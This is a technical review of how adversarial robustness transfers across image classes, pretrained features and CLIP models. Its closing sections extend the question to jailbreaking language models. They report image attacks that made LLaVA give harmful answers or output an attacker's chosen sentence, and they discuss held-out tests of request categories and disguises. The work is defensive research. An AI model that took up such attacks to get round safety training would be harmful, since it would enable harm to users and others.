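Attacking only cats during training protects the other nine CIFAR-10 classes about twice as well as attacking only cars does. An explanation of carry-over should account for both the protection and this difference. Classes may share features, so that a feature made robust for cats is also robust for trucks. The network may learn more from some images than from others, because they are hard to classify or more varied. The network may also learn to treat a perturbation as a sign of the attacked classes, since only those ever appear perturbed, and this would limit carry-over. All of these effects could occur in the same network.

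### Features that several classes share

The first explanation relies on a distinction made by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their sense, is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They consider two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and scale each feature $f$ to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

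$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. The weak features in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial distribution are an example. Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that lowers the loss, while adversarial training penalises it for relying on non-robust ones.

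To separate the two kinds of features, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that they kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each picture, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer of features gave nearly the same values as for the original. Training on the rebuilt pictures without any attacks produced a network with good robust accuracy on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the pictures instead, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

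This account predicts that robustness will partly carry over to other classes when training attacks a single class. All classes share the last layer of features, and attacks on cats penalise any fragile feature that counts for or against "cat". This makes the network more robust on trucks if it uses the same features to recognise them. But clean pictures of trucks still reward the network for using fragile features that help only to tell trucks from cars, and no attack in training discourages this.

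Experiments with ordinary transformations support the idea that a skill learned on some classes can carry over to new ones through a network's features. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, trained networks on pictures of objects pasted onto backgrounds, applying one of 18 transformations, such as rotation or blur, to every class. They then measured how far the transformation moved a network's features, relative to the average distance between the features of two random pictures. This relative distance was 0.14 for objects from training and 0.15 for new objects, compared with 0.39 when they applied other transformations to the new objects. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 0.37 for the transformation used in training and 0.50 for other transformations.

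This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that invariance transfers poorly to small classes. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the network's final output, while Speicher and colleagues measured the features just before the final layer, which can be stable even when the output is not. Stable features also don't guarantee correct answers, since Mason and colleagues found that invariance to single corruptions did not predict accuracy when those corruptions were combined.

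### Do similar classes share more?

If shared features explain carry-over, robustness should carry over best between similar classes. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found that adversarial training groups similar classes together. They removed the non-linear parts of trained networks, which leaves one weight per pixel value for each class, and compared these weights between classes. In adversarially trained networks, the CIFAR-10 classes split into vehicles and animals, with correlations close to +1 within each group and close to −1 between them. This split was much less clear in networks with ordinary training. The features of the complete networks formed similar groups.

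The single-class runs by Losch and colleagues fit this pattern only in part. Attacking one vehicle class during training recovers, on average, 47% of the robustness that full adversarial training gives to the other vehicles, and 22% of what it gives to animals. Attacking one animal class recovers 54% for vehicles and 37% for the other animals. These averages come from the published accuracies for single classes. Attacking an animal class therefore works better, even for protecting vehicles. The advantage is 15 percentage points when the tested classes are animals but only about half that when they are vehicles, so similarity does seem to have some effect, though a smaller one than the choice of which class to attack.

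How much robustness carries over between classes also depends on what fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of features that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, making a whisker detector robust would do little to make the classification of trucks robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than any feature of the data. We can't infer from shared features whether removing such blind spots around cats also removes them around trucks.

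*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarially trained classifiers become sensitive to attack in similar regions of the input, even when their architectures differ. The similarity is near zero if either network in a pair had ordinary training. This suggests that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar parts of an image, which fits the idea that robust features come from the data. But the result concerns sharing between networks, so classes within one network might still use separate features.

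### Two theories with opposite predictions

Theoretical work shows how much depends on the assumption that classes share something. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, divide each image into patches and give every class $j$ two features of its own: a robust feature $u_j$, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature $v_j$, which is weak but appears in many. All these features are orthogonal, so no class uses any part of another's. The weights $w_i$ with which a two-layer network detects class $i$ take roughly the form

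$$w_i \approx A_i u_i + B_i v_i$$

In ordinary training, $B_i$ grows faster than $A_i$ because the weak feature appears in so many patches, and the network ends up accurate but fragile. Adversarial training starts the same way, but once $B_i$ is large, the attack can cancel the weak feature, so $B_i$ stops growing while $A_i$ continues to rise. In a simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about the 150th pass through the data, then rose.

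Li and Li attack every class, but their equations suggest that if the trainer attacked only cats, the network would switch to the robust feature for cats and keep the fragile one for trucks. This is because the growth of $A_i$ and $B_i$ depends almost entirely on images of class $i$. Robust accuracy on trucks would then be close to zero, whereas it was 53% in Losch and colleagues' cat run. Real networks must therefore share something between classes that this model leaves out.

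Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a case where sharing is built into the data. A linear transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models, reads clean labelled examples of a new two-class task and then classifies a perturbed example without changing its weights. Each task has its features pointing in different random directions. But all tasks share the same average strengths $\mu$ of the features and the same covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary. The best possible robust classifier gives the features the weights

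$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the L2 budget. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 2 and 50, so the classifier relies mostly on the weak but very consistent second feature. An attacker with a budget of about 1.1 reduces this classifier's accuracy to almost zero. For that budget $\tau$ is 1 and the best weights are 1 and about 0.5, which keep accuracy under attack at about 84%. Clean accuracy falls only from nearly 100% to about 99%.

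Kumano proves that a deep enough transformer, adversarially trained on many tasks, can approach this optimum on unseen tasks as the number of clean examples grows. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited data. The network uses the clean examples to locate the new task's features, and it has already learned from attacks in earlier training how much weight to give features of a given strength and variability.

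A similar skill could explain why training on attacked cat images makes a network more robust on trucks, even when it sees trucks only in clean form. But the comparison is limited because Kumano's transformer trains on attacks in every task, whereas in Losch and colleagues' runs, training on the clean classes still rewards the network for using fragile features.

### Hard images or varied images

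Neither theory explains why training on attacked cats helps other classes more than training on attacked cars does. One possible reason is that hard classes lie near many decision boundaries. An attack on a cat might push it towards dog, frog, deer or bird, while an attack on a car would mostly push it towards truck. Training on attacked cats would then strengthen more of the boundaries that other classes depend on.

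The experiment with an eleventh class supports this explanation, because robustness on the original ten classes rose with the entropy of the added class. Each version of the added class combined five CIFAR-100 classes, so the number of kinds of object can't explain the trend. Entropy might still partly measure variety within the added class, if rodents, for example, vary more in shape and pose than pieces of furniture.

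The idea that the hardest examples provide most of the robustness holds up less well for individual images. Attacking random images during training gave about as much robustness as attacking the hardest ones, even when only a tenth of the training set was attacked. On CIFAR-10, a random 5,000 images contain about 500 of the hardest 5,000, so the random set should have given much less robustness if the hardest images provided most of it. When Losch and colleagues adapted ImageNet-200 networks to pictures of flowers, random images gave consistently better robustness than the hardest ones.

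These results fit their conjecture that variety matters more than closeness to a boundary, since a random sample covers the whole range of images, while the hardest images may resemble one another. But Losch and colleagues ranked images only by measures of difficulty and did not measure the variety of the attacked sets, so the poor results with the easiest images could be due to low variety, low difficulty or both. A better test would compare sets of images with equal entropy but different variety, and then sets with equal variety but different entropy.

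When a single class is attacked, difficulty remains the better-supported explanation, because the differences between classes are large and follow entropy fairly closely. Variety seems to matter more for large sets of attacked images, possibly because a large random sample already contains enough images near every boundary, so adding more hard ones helps little.

### A bias towards the attacked class

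In all ten single-class runs, the attacked class became more robust than under full adversarial training (84% against 60% for deer). The network may have learned to associate perturbations with that class, but this explanation is inferred from the accuracies, and Losch and colleagues do not propose it.

Networks can learn labels from small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture so that an ordinary network classified it as some other class, and then gave it that wrong label. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the wrong labels at random and 43.7% when they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs. In the second case, the networks could have fitted the training labels from the visible objects alone, which would have made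 them wrong on nearly every test picture. They still learned much of the information in the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues computed their perturbations once and pushed each picture towards its new label, whereas the attack in adversarial training pushes a deer picture away from "deer" and adapts as the network learns. If traces of perturbation led the network to answer "deer", the attack would avoid leaving them, because it searches for the change with the highest loss and is allowed to leave the picture unchanged. A perturbation is therefore a much less reliable clue to the class than the blur in Zaidi and colleagues' experiments, since the blur can't adapt.

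A shifted decision boundary could produce the same result without any clue. Suppose a deer picture and a horse picture differ by 0.8 in the direction that the network uses to separate them, and the attack budget is 0.5. Full adversarial training can't protect both, because even a boundary halfway between them is only 0.4 from each. If the trainer attacks only deer, training can move the boundary to 0.6 from the deer picture. No allowed attack on the deer then succeeds, and the network still classifies the clean horse correctly, but a change of just over 0.2 makes it classify the horse as a deer.

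Real classes usually lie much farther apart than this. Li and Li note that typical perturbation budgets are often much smaller than the distance between classes. If networks do make such a trade-off, it is probably because they can't learn a boundary that uses all of the gap. A network may also have limited capacity, and so protect one class better when it doesn't have to protect nine others.

The accuracies give some support to the idea that a bias limits carry-over. With full adversarial training, the network misclassifies 59% of attacked cats. Attacking only cats during training lowers this to 50%, about 15% fewer errors. The same reduction is 17% for dogs and at least 48% for each of the other eight classes. Cats and dogs gain the least from being the only attacked class, and the runs that attack only cats or only dogs also protect the other classes best. Perhaps clean dogs in the cat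 run prevent the network from labelling every doubtful picture "cat", and clean cats in the dog run do the same for the label "dog".

However, the other eight classes show no clear pattern. With TRADES, robustness rose both for cats, the attacked class, and for the other nine classes, so making the attacked class more robust need not make the others less robust.

A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each label to each class, could settle the question. The most important one would cover attacked test pictures from all ten single-class runs and from full adversarial training. The attack should not target a particular wrong label, because that would determine the result. If there is a bias, the most common wrong label should change with the attacked class. Two more matrices would help identify its cause. The table shows what each explanation predicts for trucks in the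 cat run.

| Explanation | Attacked trucks | Clean trucks | Trucks with perturbations copied from cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation serves as a clue | mostly "cat" | no extra "cat" errors | often "cat" |
| Boundary shifts away from cats | "cat" more often than under full training | extra "cat" errors | mostly "truck" |
| More capacity for protecting cats | wrong labels mostly "car" | no extra "cat" errors | mostly "truck" |

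### Failure in the features or in the final layer

If a bias is the problem, the features may be robust even for classes that the network fails to protect. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Losch and colleagues, who varied how much attacked images count in training. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, attacking between 10 and 90 of the classes, and measured robustness on both the attacked and the unattacked classes. They then adapted each network to CIFAR-10 by training only a new final classifier on clean images, as in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019).

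Losch and colleagues compared three weightings. The table shows how much each attacked training image counts relative to a clean one, where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of attacked and clean training images.

| Weighting | Formula | With 10 attacked classes | With 90 attacked classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image counts equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both sets count equally | $\lvert B\rvert/\lvert A\rvert$ | 9 | 0.11 |
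| Attacked set counts more | from $2\lvert B\rvert/\lvert A\rvert$ to $10\lvert B\rvert/\lvert A\rvert$ | 18 | 1.11 |

With 10 attacked classes, giving the attacked and unattacked sets equal weight raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 30%. But equal weighting did not match full adversarial training as the number of attacked classes grew, because each attacked image then counts for very little. Giving the attacked set more weight worked best on CIFAR-10. It also raised robust accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-100 classes, but robust and clean accuracy were both low on the unattacked ones.

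This pattern fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues. When all images have equal weight and 90 of the 100 classes are clean, training favors keeping fragile features. A new classifier trained on clean images will use them, which would explain the 8%. Giving attacked images more weight discourages these features, so the new classifier has to rely on more robust ones.

A new final layer can't easily restore what the earlier layers have discarded. Speicher and colleagues showed this by pasting small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 pictures. A network that had learned to ignore the objects identified them only 15% of the time after its final layer was replaced, compared with 56% for a network trained on the pictures without objects.

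Losch and colleagues used the same heavy weighting, attacked only 30% of the images in one dataset, and matched full adversarial training on a second dataset. Clean and robust accuracy rose together on the second dataset, whereas within a single dataset one usually rises at the expense of the other. They suggest that a few attacked images may be enough to learn all the robust features that carry over to other tasks.

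The results therefore suggest that at least part of the failure on unattacked classes lies in the final layer. At a weight of 18, a mistake on an attacked otter adds 18 times as much to the loss as the same mistake on a clean motorcycle, so labelling doubtful pictures as one of the attacked classes lowers the loss. The low clean accuracy on unattacked classes fits this explanation, and it can't come from the network using a perturbation as a clue to the class, since clean pictures have no perturbation.

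But CIFAR-10 is also an easier test, with ten broad classes instead of 100 narrow ones. The network might not have learned features that CIFAR-10 doesn't require, such as those that separate a bicycle from a motorcycle. In that case the features would also be at fault.

A more direct test would use the same dataset. Researchers could freeze the features of a CIFAR-100 network, retrain its final layer on clean pictures of all 100 classes, weighting the classes equally, and attack the classes that were clean in the original training. A large rise in robust accuracy would show that the old final layer was the main problem, while little change would suggest that the problem was in the features. The same test on the cat and car runs would show how much of the difference between them comes from the final layer, and it would need no further adversarial training.

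## Whether large-scale pretraining changes the answer

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from a single, fairly small dataset. Developers more often start with a network already trained on a much larger collection of pictures, a stage called pretraining, and adapt it to their own task. Pretraining on far more kinds of object may give a network features that more classes share. If so, training it against attacks on some classes should protect the others better than it did on CIFAR-10.

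### A new final layer on robust features

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) tested an early version of this idea. They trained a network adversarially on one set of classes, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer on clean pictures of other classes. The new layer was never trained on attacked pictures, so it could not learn to favour the attacked classes, whereas the final layer in Losch and colleagues' single-class runs may have done so. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack is 20-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

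| Adversarial training on | New final layer for | Clean | Robust | Robust, after adversarial training on the tested dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | the same 50 | 65.0 | 25.2 | – |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 50 | 58.5 | 15.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 17.7 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.6 | 11.6 | 22.8 |

The random split of CIFAR-100 gives the cleanest comparison. Robust accuracy on the 50 new classes was 63% of robust accuracy on the 50 classes attacked during training, while features from ordinary training gave 0% robust accuracy on both sets. Shafahi and colleagues average the two halves to get 20.5% and conclude that this matches adversarial training on all 100 classes, which gave 22.8%. That conclusion is too generous, because each of their classifiers chose among only 50 labels.

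Less robustness carried over when the dataset changed. The network transferred from CIFAR-100 recovered 39% of the robustness that adversarial training gives on CIFAR-10, and the reverse transfer recovered 51%. Starting from ImageNet, which is far larger, did not clearly help. With an attack budget of 5/255, the network transferred from ImageNet reached 22.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 43% of the 53.1% reached by a network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

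Freezing the features costs clean accuracy, so the researchers also retrained the whole network on clean pictures. To stop it from forgetting its robustness, they added a penalty for moving away from the old features:

$$\min_{w,\theta} \; L(z(x,\theta), y, w) + \lambda \, \| z(x,\theta) - z(x,\theta_r) \|_2$$

Here $z$ gives the features, $w$ the weights of the final layer, $\theta$ the weights of the other layers and $\theta_r$ their values after adversarial training. With almost no penalty, the network transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 reached 89.1% clean accuracy but only 0.6% robust accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.005$ it reached 79.4% and 17.6%, which matched the frozen network's robust accuracy and exceeded its clean accuracy by 7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore loses robust features unless something limits how much they change.

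When the new task had few images per class, the frozen features gave better robust and clean accuracy than adversarial training on that task. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness.

### Image-text models

A new final layer changes the classifier as well as the classes. Image-text models avoid this problem. CLIP, the best-known of them, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. It has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, of the same length. To classify a picture $x$, the user writes a short description $t_c$ of each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and picks the class with the highest score:

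$$s_c(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_c))$$

The cosine between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Adding a class to CLIP requires only the class's name, so researchers can train CLIP on attacks against one list of classes, then test it on another list without changing the weights again. They call this a zero-shot test.

Pretraining alone gives no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked the original CLIP model, which was pretrained on 400 million images, with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. Its robust accuracy was 0.0% on ImageNet and averaged 0.0% on 13 other datasets.

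Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, therefore continued the training with attacks. Their method, TeCoA, keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to give an attacked picture the right class name:

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log \frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c(x+\delta)}}$$

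Mao and colleagues use ordinary adversarial training with text embeddings in place of a final layer. They report an average gain of more than 31 points over CLIP across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

The sum in this formula covers only the class names used in training. As Schlarmann and colleagues point out, training can therefore distort how pictures relate to every other name. Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It trains the encoder to give an attacked picture the same embedding that the original CLIP gives to the clean one:

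$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Shafahi and colleagues preserved robust features while training on clean images. FARE instead trains on adversarial images while preserving the features of the original CLIP, which is not robust. It needs only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

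A theorem explains why this should help with classes that training never named. If two embeddings $u$ and $v$ of a picture are close, their scores are close for every possible text:

$$|\cos(u, \psi(t)) - \cos(v, \psi(t))| \le \frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2}{\max(\|u\|_2, \|v\|_2)}$$

Suppose the embeddings have length 10 and an attack moves one by 0.1. No score can then change by more than 0.02, so the attack can cut the correct class's lead by at most 0.04. It can't change the prediction for a picture of a truck if the correct class leads by 0.1, but it might for a picture of one car model that leads a similar model by only 0.03. The guarantee covers any class name, but it depends on how far an attack moves the picture's embedding. FARE limits this only on ImageNet pictures, so robustness on new kinds of picture still depends on generalization from those pictures.

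### Robust accuracy on new datasets

The table shows Schlarmann and colleagues' results, in percent, for a large version of CLIP. They trained and tested with a budget of 4/255, using the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
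| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

On average, these results are strong evidence that robustness carries over from ImageNet to other datasets. TeCoA's attack defence rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that it still classifies correctly under attack, works out at 59% both on ImageNet and on the other datasets. FARE's is 47% on ImageNet and 53% on the others. Much of the drop in TeCoA's robust accuracy outside ImageNet therefore comes from its lower clean accuracy there.

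Comparing the two methods also shows that some of the robustness depends on the class names used in training. TeCoA beats FARE by 11 points on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, but that lead disappears on the other datasets.

However, the 13 datasets are not equally new. Two of them contain drawings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet's own classes, and others share many classes with it. PCAM, a collection of tissue images with two possible labels, is uninformative because the original CLIP scores 52.0% on clean images, barely better than guessing. FARE's 50.2% under attack is therefore no sign of robustness, yet it raises the average. The results on individual datasets are less flattering. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

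| Dataset | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, everyday objects | 93.4 → 74.3 | 96.0 → 74.4 |
| Oxford Pets, breeds of cat and dog | 76.1 → 55.2 | 87.1 → 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 → 37.1 | 77.7 → 34.6 |
| Flowers-102 | 38.4 → 12.4 | 58.1 → 12.5 |
| Stanford Cars, 196 models | 37.9 → 8.4 | 63.8 → 12.7 |
| FGVC-Aircraft, 100 types | 11.8 → 2.1 | 22.0 → 2.6 |

ImageNet has classes such as "sports car" and "airliner", but not particular models of car or aircraft. On flowers, cars and aircraft together, TeCoA keeps only 26% of its correct answers under attack and FARE keeps 19%, compared with almost 80% on STL-10. This fits the view that robustness is learned class by class, but similar car models also have similar scores, so the same movement of the embedding changes more predictions. Adversarial training on the car pictures would show how much of the loss is unavoidable. Without that figure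 we can't calculate a recovered share, and the zero-shot averages are weaker evidence about carry-over than the CIFAR-10 runs, even though they come from a far larger model.

CLIP also lost some of its existing abilities during adversarial fine-tuning. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 22.5% with TeCoA and to 18.3% with FARE.

Robustness did carry over to tasks other than classification. LLaVA answers questions about pictures by passing CLIP's embeddings to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced its image encoder with FARE and retrained nothing else. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 0.0% to 30.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. They also tried to make LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder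 and none against FARE.

### Progress since 2024

Later methods mostly try to limit the damage to CLIP's general knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that direct adversarial fine-tuning may overfit, and use the original model to guide training in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) adds a loss based on which parts of the image match the text. The earlier *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses relations between class names to extend robustness from familiar to new categories.

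*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines TeCoA and FARE in a method called CARE. CARE trains one copy of the image encoder with each loss, plus an extra term that pulls each copy's output on clean pictures towards the other's. The final encoder is a running average of the two copies' weights. On the large CLIP model, at 4/255, it reached 47.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet. On the 13 other datasets it reached 34.5%, about 2 points above the better of TeCoA and FARE. The figures for TeCoA and FARE are identical to those of Schlarmann and colleagues, so they aren't independent confirmation of the earlier results.

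A comparison on a smaller CLIP model is more informative, because Nguyen and colleagues retrained all five methods on ImageNet with the same budget.

| Method | ImageNet, robust | 13 other datasets, robust | 13 other datasets, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 28.6 | 23.0 | 40.7 |
| FARE | 19.1 | 23.5 | 47.6 |
| Guidance from the original model | 27.4 | 24.0 | 42.6 |
| Text-guided attention | 28.8 | 23.3 | 40.9 |
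| CARE | 25.4 | 25.6 | 49.1 |

Robust accuracy on new datasets ranges from 23.0% to 25.6%, so under equal conditions the newest of these methods gains less than 3 points over the one from 2022. Clean accuracy improves more. Nguyen and colleagues argue that training on images alone transfers robustness better than training with class names. Their table supports this for clean accuracy, but hardly for robust accuracy, where FARE leads TeCoA by half a point.

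One of their side results is more directly relevant to carry-over. On the large model, the copy trained with TeCoA's loss was more robust than ordinary TeCoA on ImageNet (49.4% against 44.3%) but less robust on the other datasets (28.4% against 31.9%). Extra robustness on the trained classes came with less robustness elsewhere, as it did when Losch and colleagues gave attacked images more weight.

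Gains reported in separate papers are hard to compare. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA was originally trained with a weak two-step attack with a budget of 1/255, and that later settings improved it. Text-guided attention was tuned on a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, and its settings work less well on the full dataset. *AGFT* (2026) retunes the learning rate of Wang and colleagues' method for the same reason.

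### Pretraining and unfamiliar perturbation types

The CLIP tests change the classes but keep the perturbation type. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) changes the perturbation type instead. It compares 40 pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million weights, each fine-tuned adversarially on six small datasets with L-infinity noise at 4/255. Every class is attacked during training, so the results are evidence about the type-bound view but not about held-out classes.

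The researchers fine-tuned with two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES, and in three ways: the whole network for 50 passes through the data, the whole network for 5 passes, or only the final layer for 50. In total, they trained 1,440 classifiers. They tested each on clean images, on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. Only the L2 attacks, L1 attacks and corruptions were new to the classifiers, although the guide describes all five conditions as unseen in training.

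The best configuration was a large convolutional network with ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, an extended version of ImageNet. After 50 passes with TRADES, it averaged about 66% accuracy over the six datasets and five conditions. The best result was about 41% with 5 passes and about 43% with only the final layer trained. Convolutional networks also came first on every dataset, ahead of the attention-based designs that have received more interest.

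Adversarial pretraining helped only when fine-tuning was limited. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places after 5 passes of fine-tuning and when only the final layer was fine-tuned, but the best of them ranked ninth after 50 full passes. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' results. If fine-tuning barely changes the features, they have to be robust already. A long run of adversarial fine-tuning can make ordinary features robust, so broad pretraining then matters for the quality of its features rather than their robustness.

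Large networks also did better than small ones, especially with TRADES, though the gain was modest after adversarial pretraining. A convolutional network with CLIP-style pretraining on captioned images ranked fourth. Only five of the 40 networks had CLIP-style pretraining and only five had adversarial pretraining, so the rankings of these two groups are based on few examples.

The guide also measures whether the same networks do well under every condition. The average correlation between conditions was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. This is limited evidence that robustness is general, because a network that recognises more clean pictures will tend to score higher under every perturbation. Correlating attack defence rates instead of accuracies would remove much of this effect. The guide's overall scores have the same weakness, since two of their five conditions are clean pictures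 and the attack used in training.

### Language models

Attackers can also change the words in a model's input, so *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends FARE's approach to CLIP's text encoder. For language models that answer requests, the more serious concern is jailbreaking, in which an attacker gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

The grid of classes and perturbations has a close counterpart in safety training for language models. The rows are categories of harmful request, such as fraud or harassment, and the columns are ways of rewording or disguising a request. A held-out pair is a category and a disguise that safety training included separately but never together. The test is whether a model that refuses plain requests for help with fraud, and disguised requests in other categories, also refuses disguised requests for help with fraud.

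Three differences affect how to read such a test. First, a language model should refuse a harmful request in any row, whereas an image classifier must give an attacked truck and an attacked cat different labels. Carry-over between rows should therefore be easier for language models, and success would be weaker evidence of a general skill. Second, if safety training pairs a disguise only with harmful requests, the model may refuse everything phrased that way, so the test also needs harmless requests in the same disguise. Third, the difficulty of two columns is harder to match because rewording has no natural budget like an L2 length, and someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

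Schlarmann and colleagues ran a small experiment that covers part of such a grid, although the attacker changed an image instead of the words. They gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests together with an attacked image. The table shows how many answers were harmful with the original image encoder and with TeCoA's. The total includes three requests from a fourth category.

| Image budget | Identity attacks, of 11 | Disinformation, of 13 | Crime, of 13 | All, of 40 |
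|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 / 3 | 5 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 14 |
| 16/255 | 10 / 3 | 9 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 24 / 14 |
| 32/255 | 11 / 2 | 11 / 9 | 3 / 1 | 28 / 14 |
| 64/255 | 11 / 10 | 13 / 9 | 9 / 1 | 36 / 23 |

For perturbations up to 32/255, the robust encoder keeps the total the same as it is without an attack. At 64/255, the protection fails almost completely for identity attacks but holds for crime, a difference that the total doesn't show. FARE's encoder gave a similar pattern.

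The experiment doesn't test held-out pairs, because the encoder's adversarial training used ImageNet photographs and no categories of request. The counts are also small. Schlarmann and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. The budgets support this warning, because the encoder was trained at 4/255 and loses many of its correct classifications at that budget. Complete protection at eight times that budget therefore suggests a weak attack.

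These counts also cannot show how a language model's own safety training generalises, because LLaVA's language model stayed the same throughout. A direct test would need the same three-way comparison as for held-out image pairs, between a model trained on everything, one trained without a particular pair of disguise and category, and one trained without that disguise in any category.

### Which combinations were really held out?

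Any test of new combinations depends on knowing what the training data contained. Losch and colleagues could list every image in CIFAR-10 and say which ones they had attacked. Nobody can do this for the 400 million captioned web images used to train CLIP, or for the text used to train a large language model. In the CLIP studies, "zero-shot" means that a dataset was not used in the adversarial fine-tuning. CLIP's pretraining data may still include many similar images, or even the same ones.

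How much this matters depends on the perturbation. Clean pictures of the tested class are not a problem, since the definition of systematic adversarial robustness requires the model to have been trained on the class. Adversarial noise is also relatively safe, because an attacker computes it from the weights of the finished network. Pretraining data may include pictures that someone perturbed to fool an older network, but the original CLIP's score of 0.0% shows that any such pictures gave it no useful protection. The robustness of TeCoA and FARE on new datasets must therefore depend on their adversarial fine-tuning, even if features from pretraining helped that robustness carry over.

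Natural perturbations are much harder to hold out of the pretraining data. The original CLIP recognises 59.6% of the sketches of ImageNet classes, but it may well have seen captioned sketches of the same objects during training. The common corruptions in the 2025 guide include JPEG compression, and many photographs on the web are JPEG files. For changes like these, a high score doesn't show whether robustness carried over from other classes or was learned directly for that class.

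This problem is worst for language models, because web text includes harmful requests in many wordings, examples of models refusing them, and discussions of known attacks. A developer can remove exact copies of a test request from the training data but can easily miss paraphrases and translations. A developer who withholds a pair only from safety training therefore doesn't know whether pretraining already covered it.

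Subtracting the score of a model that never trained on the disguise only partly solves the problem. Pretraining may have taught the model to recognise fraud in that disguise without teaching it to refuse. Safety training on other categories could then lead it to refuse, and the score would rise even though the combination was not new to the model. Researchers could instead pretrain two smaller models, one of them on data filtered to exclude fraud in that disguise, or invent a disguise after the training data were collected. Filtering on this scale is expensive and never complete, and a newly invented disguise may still resemble an old one.
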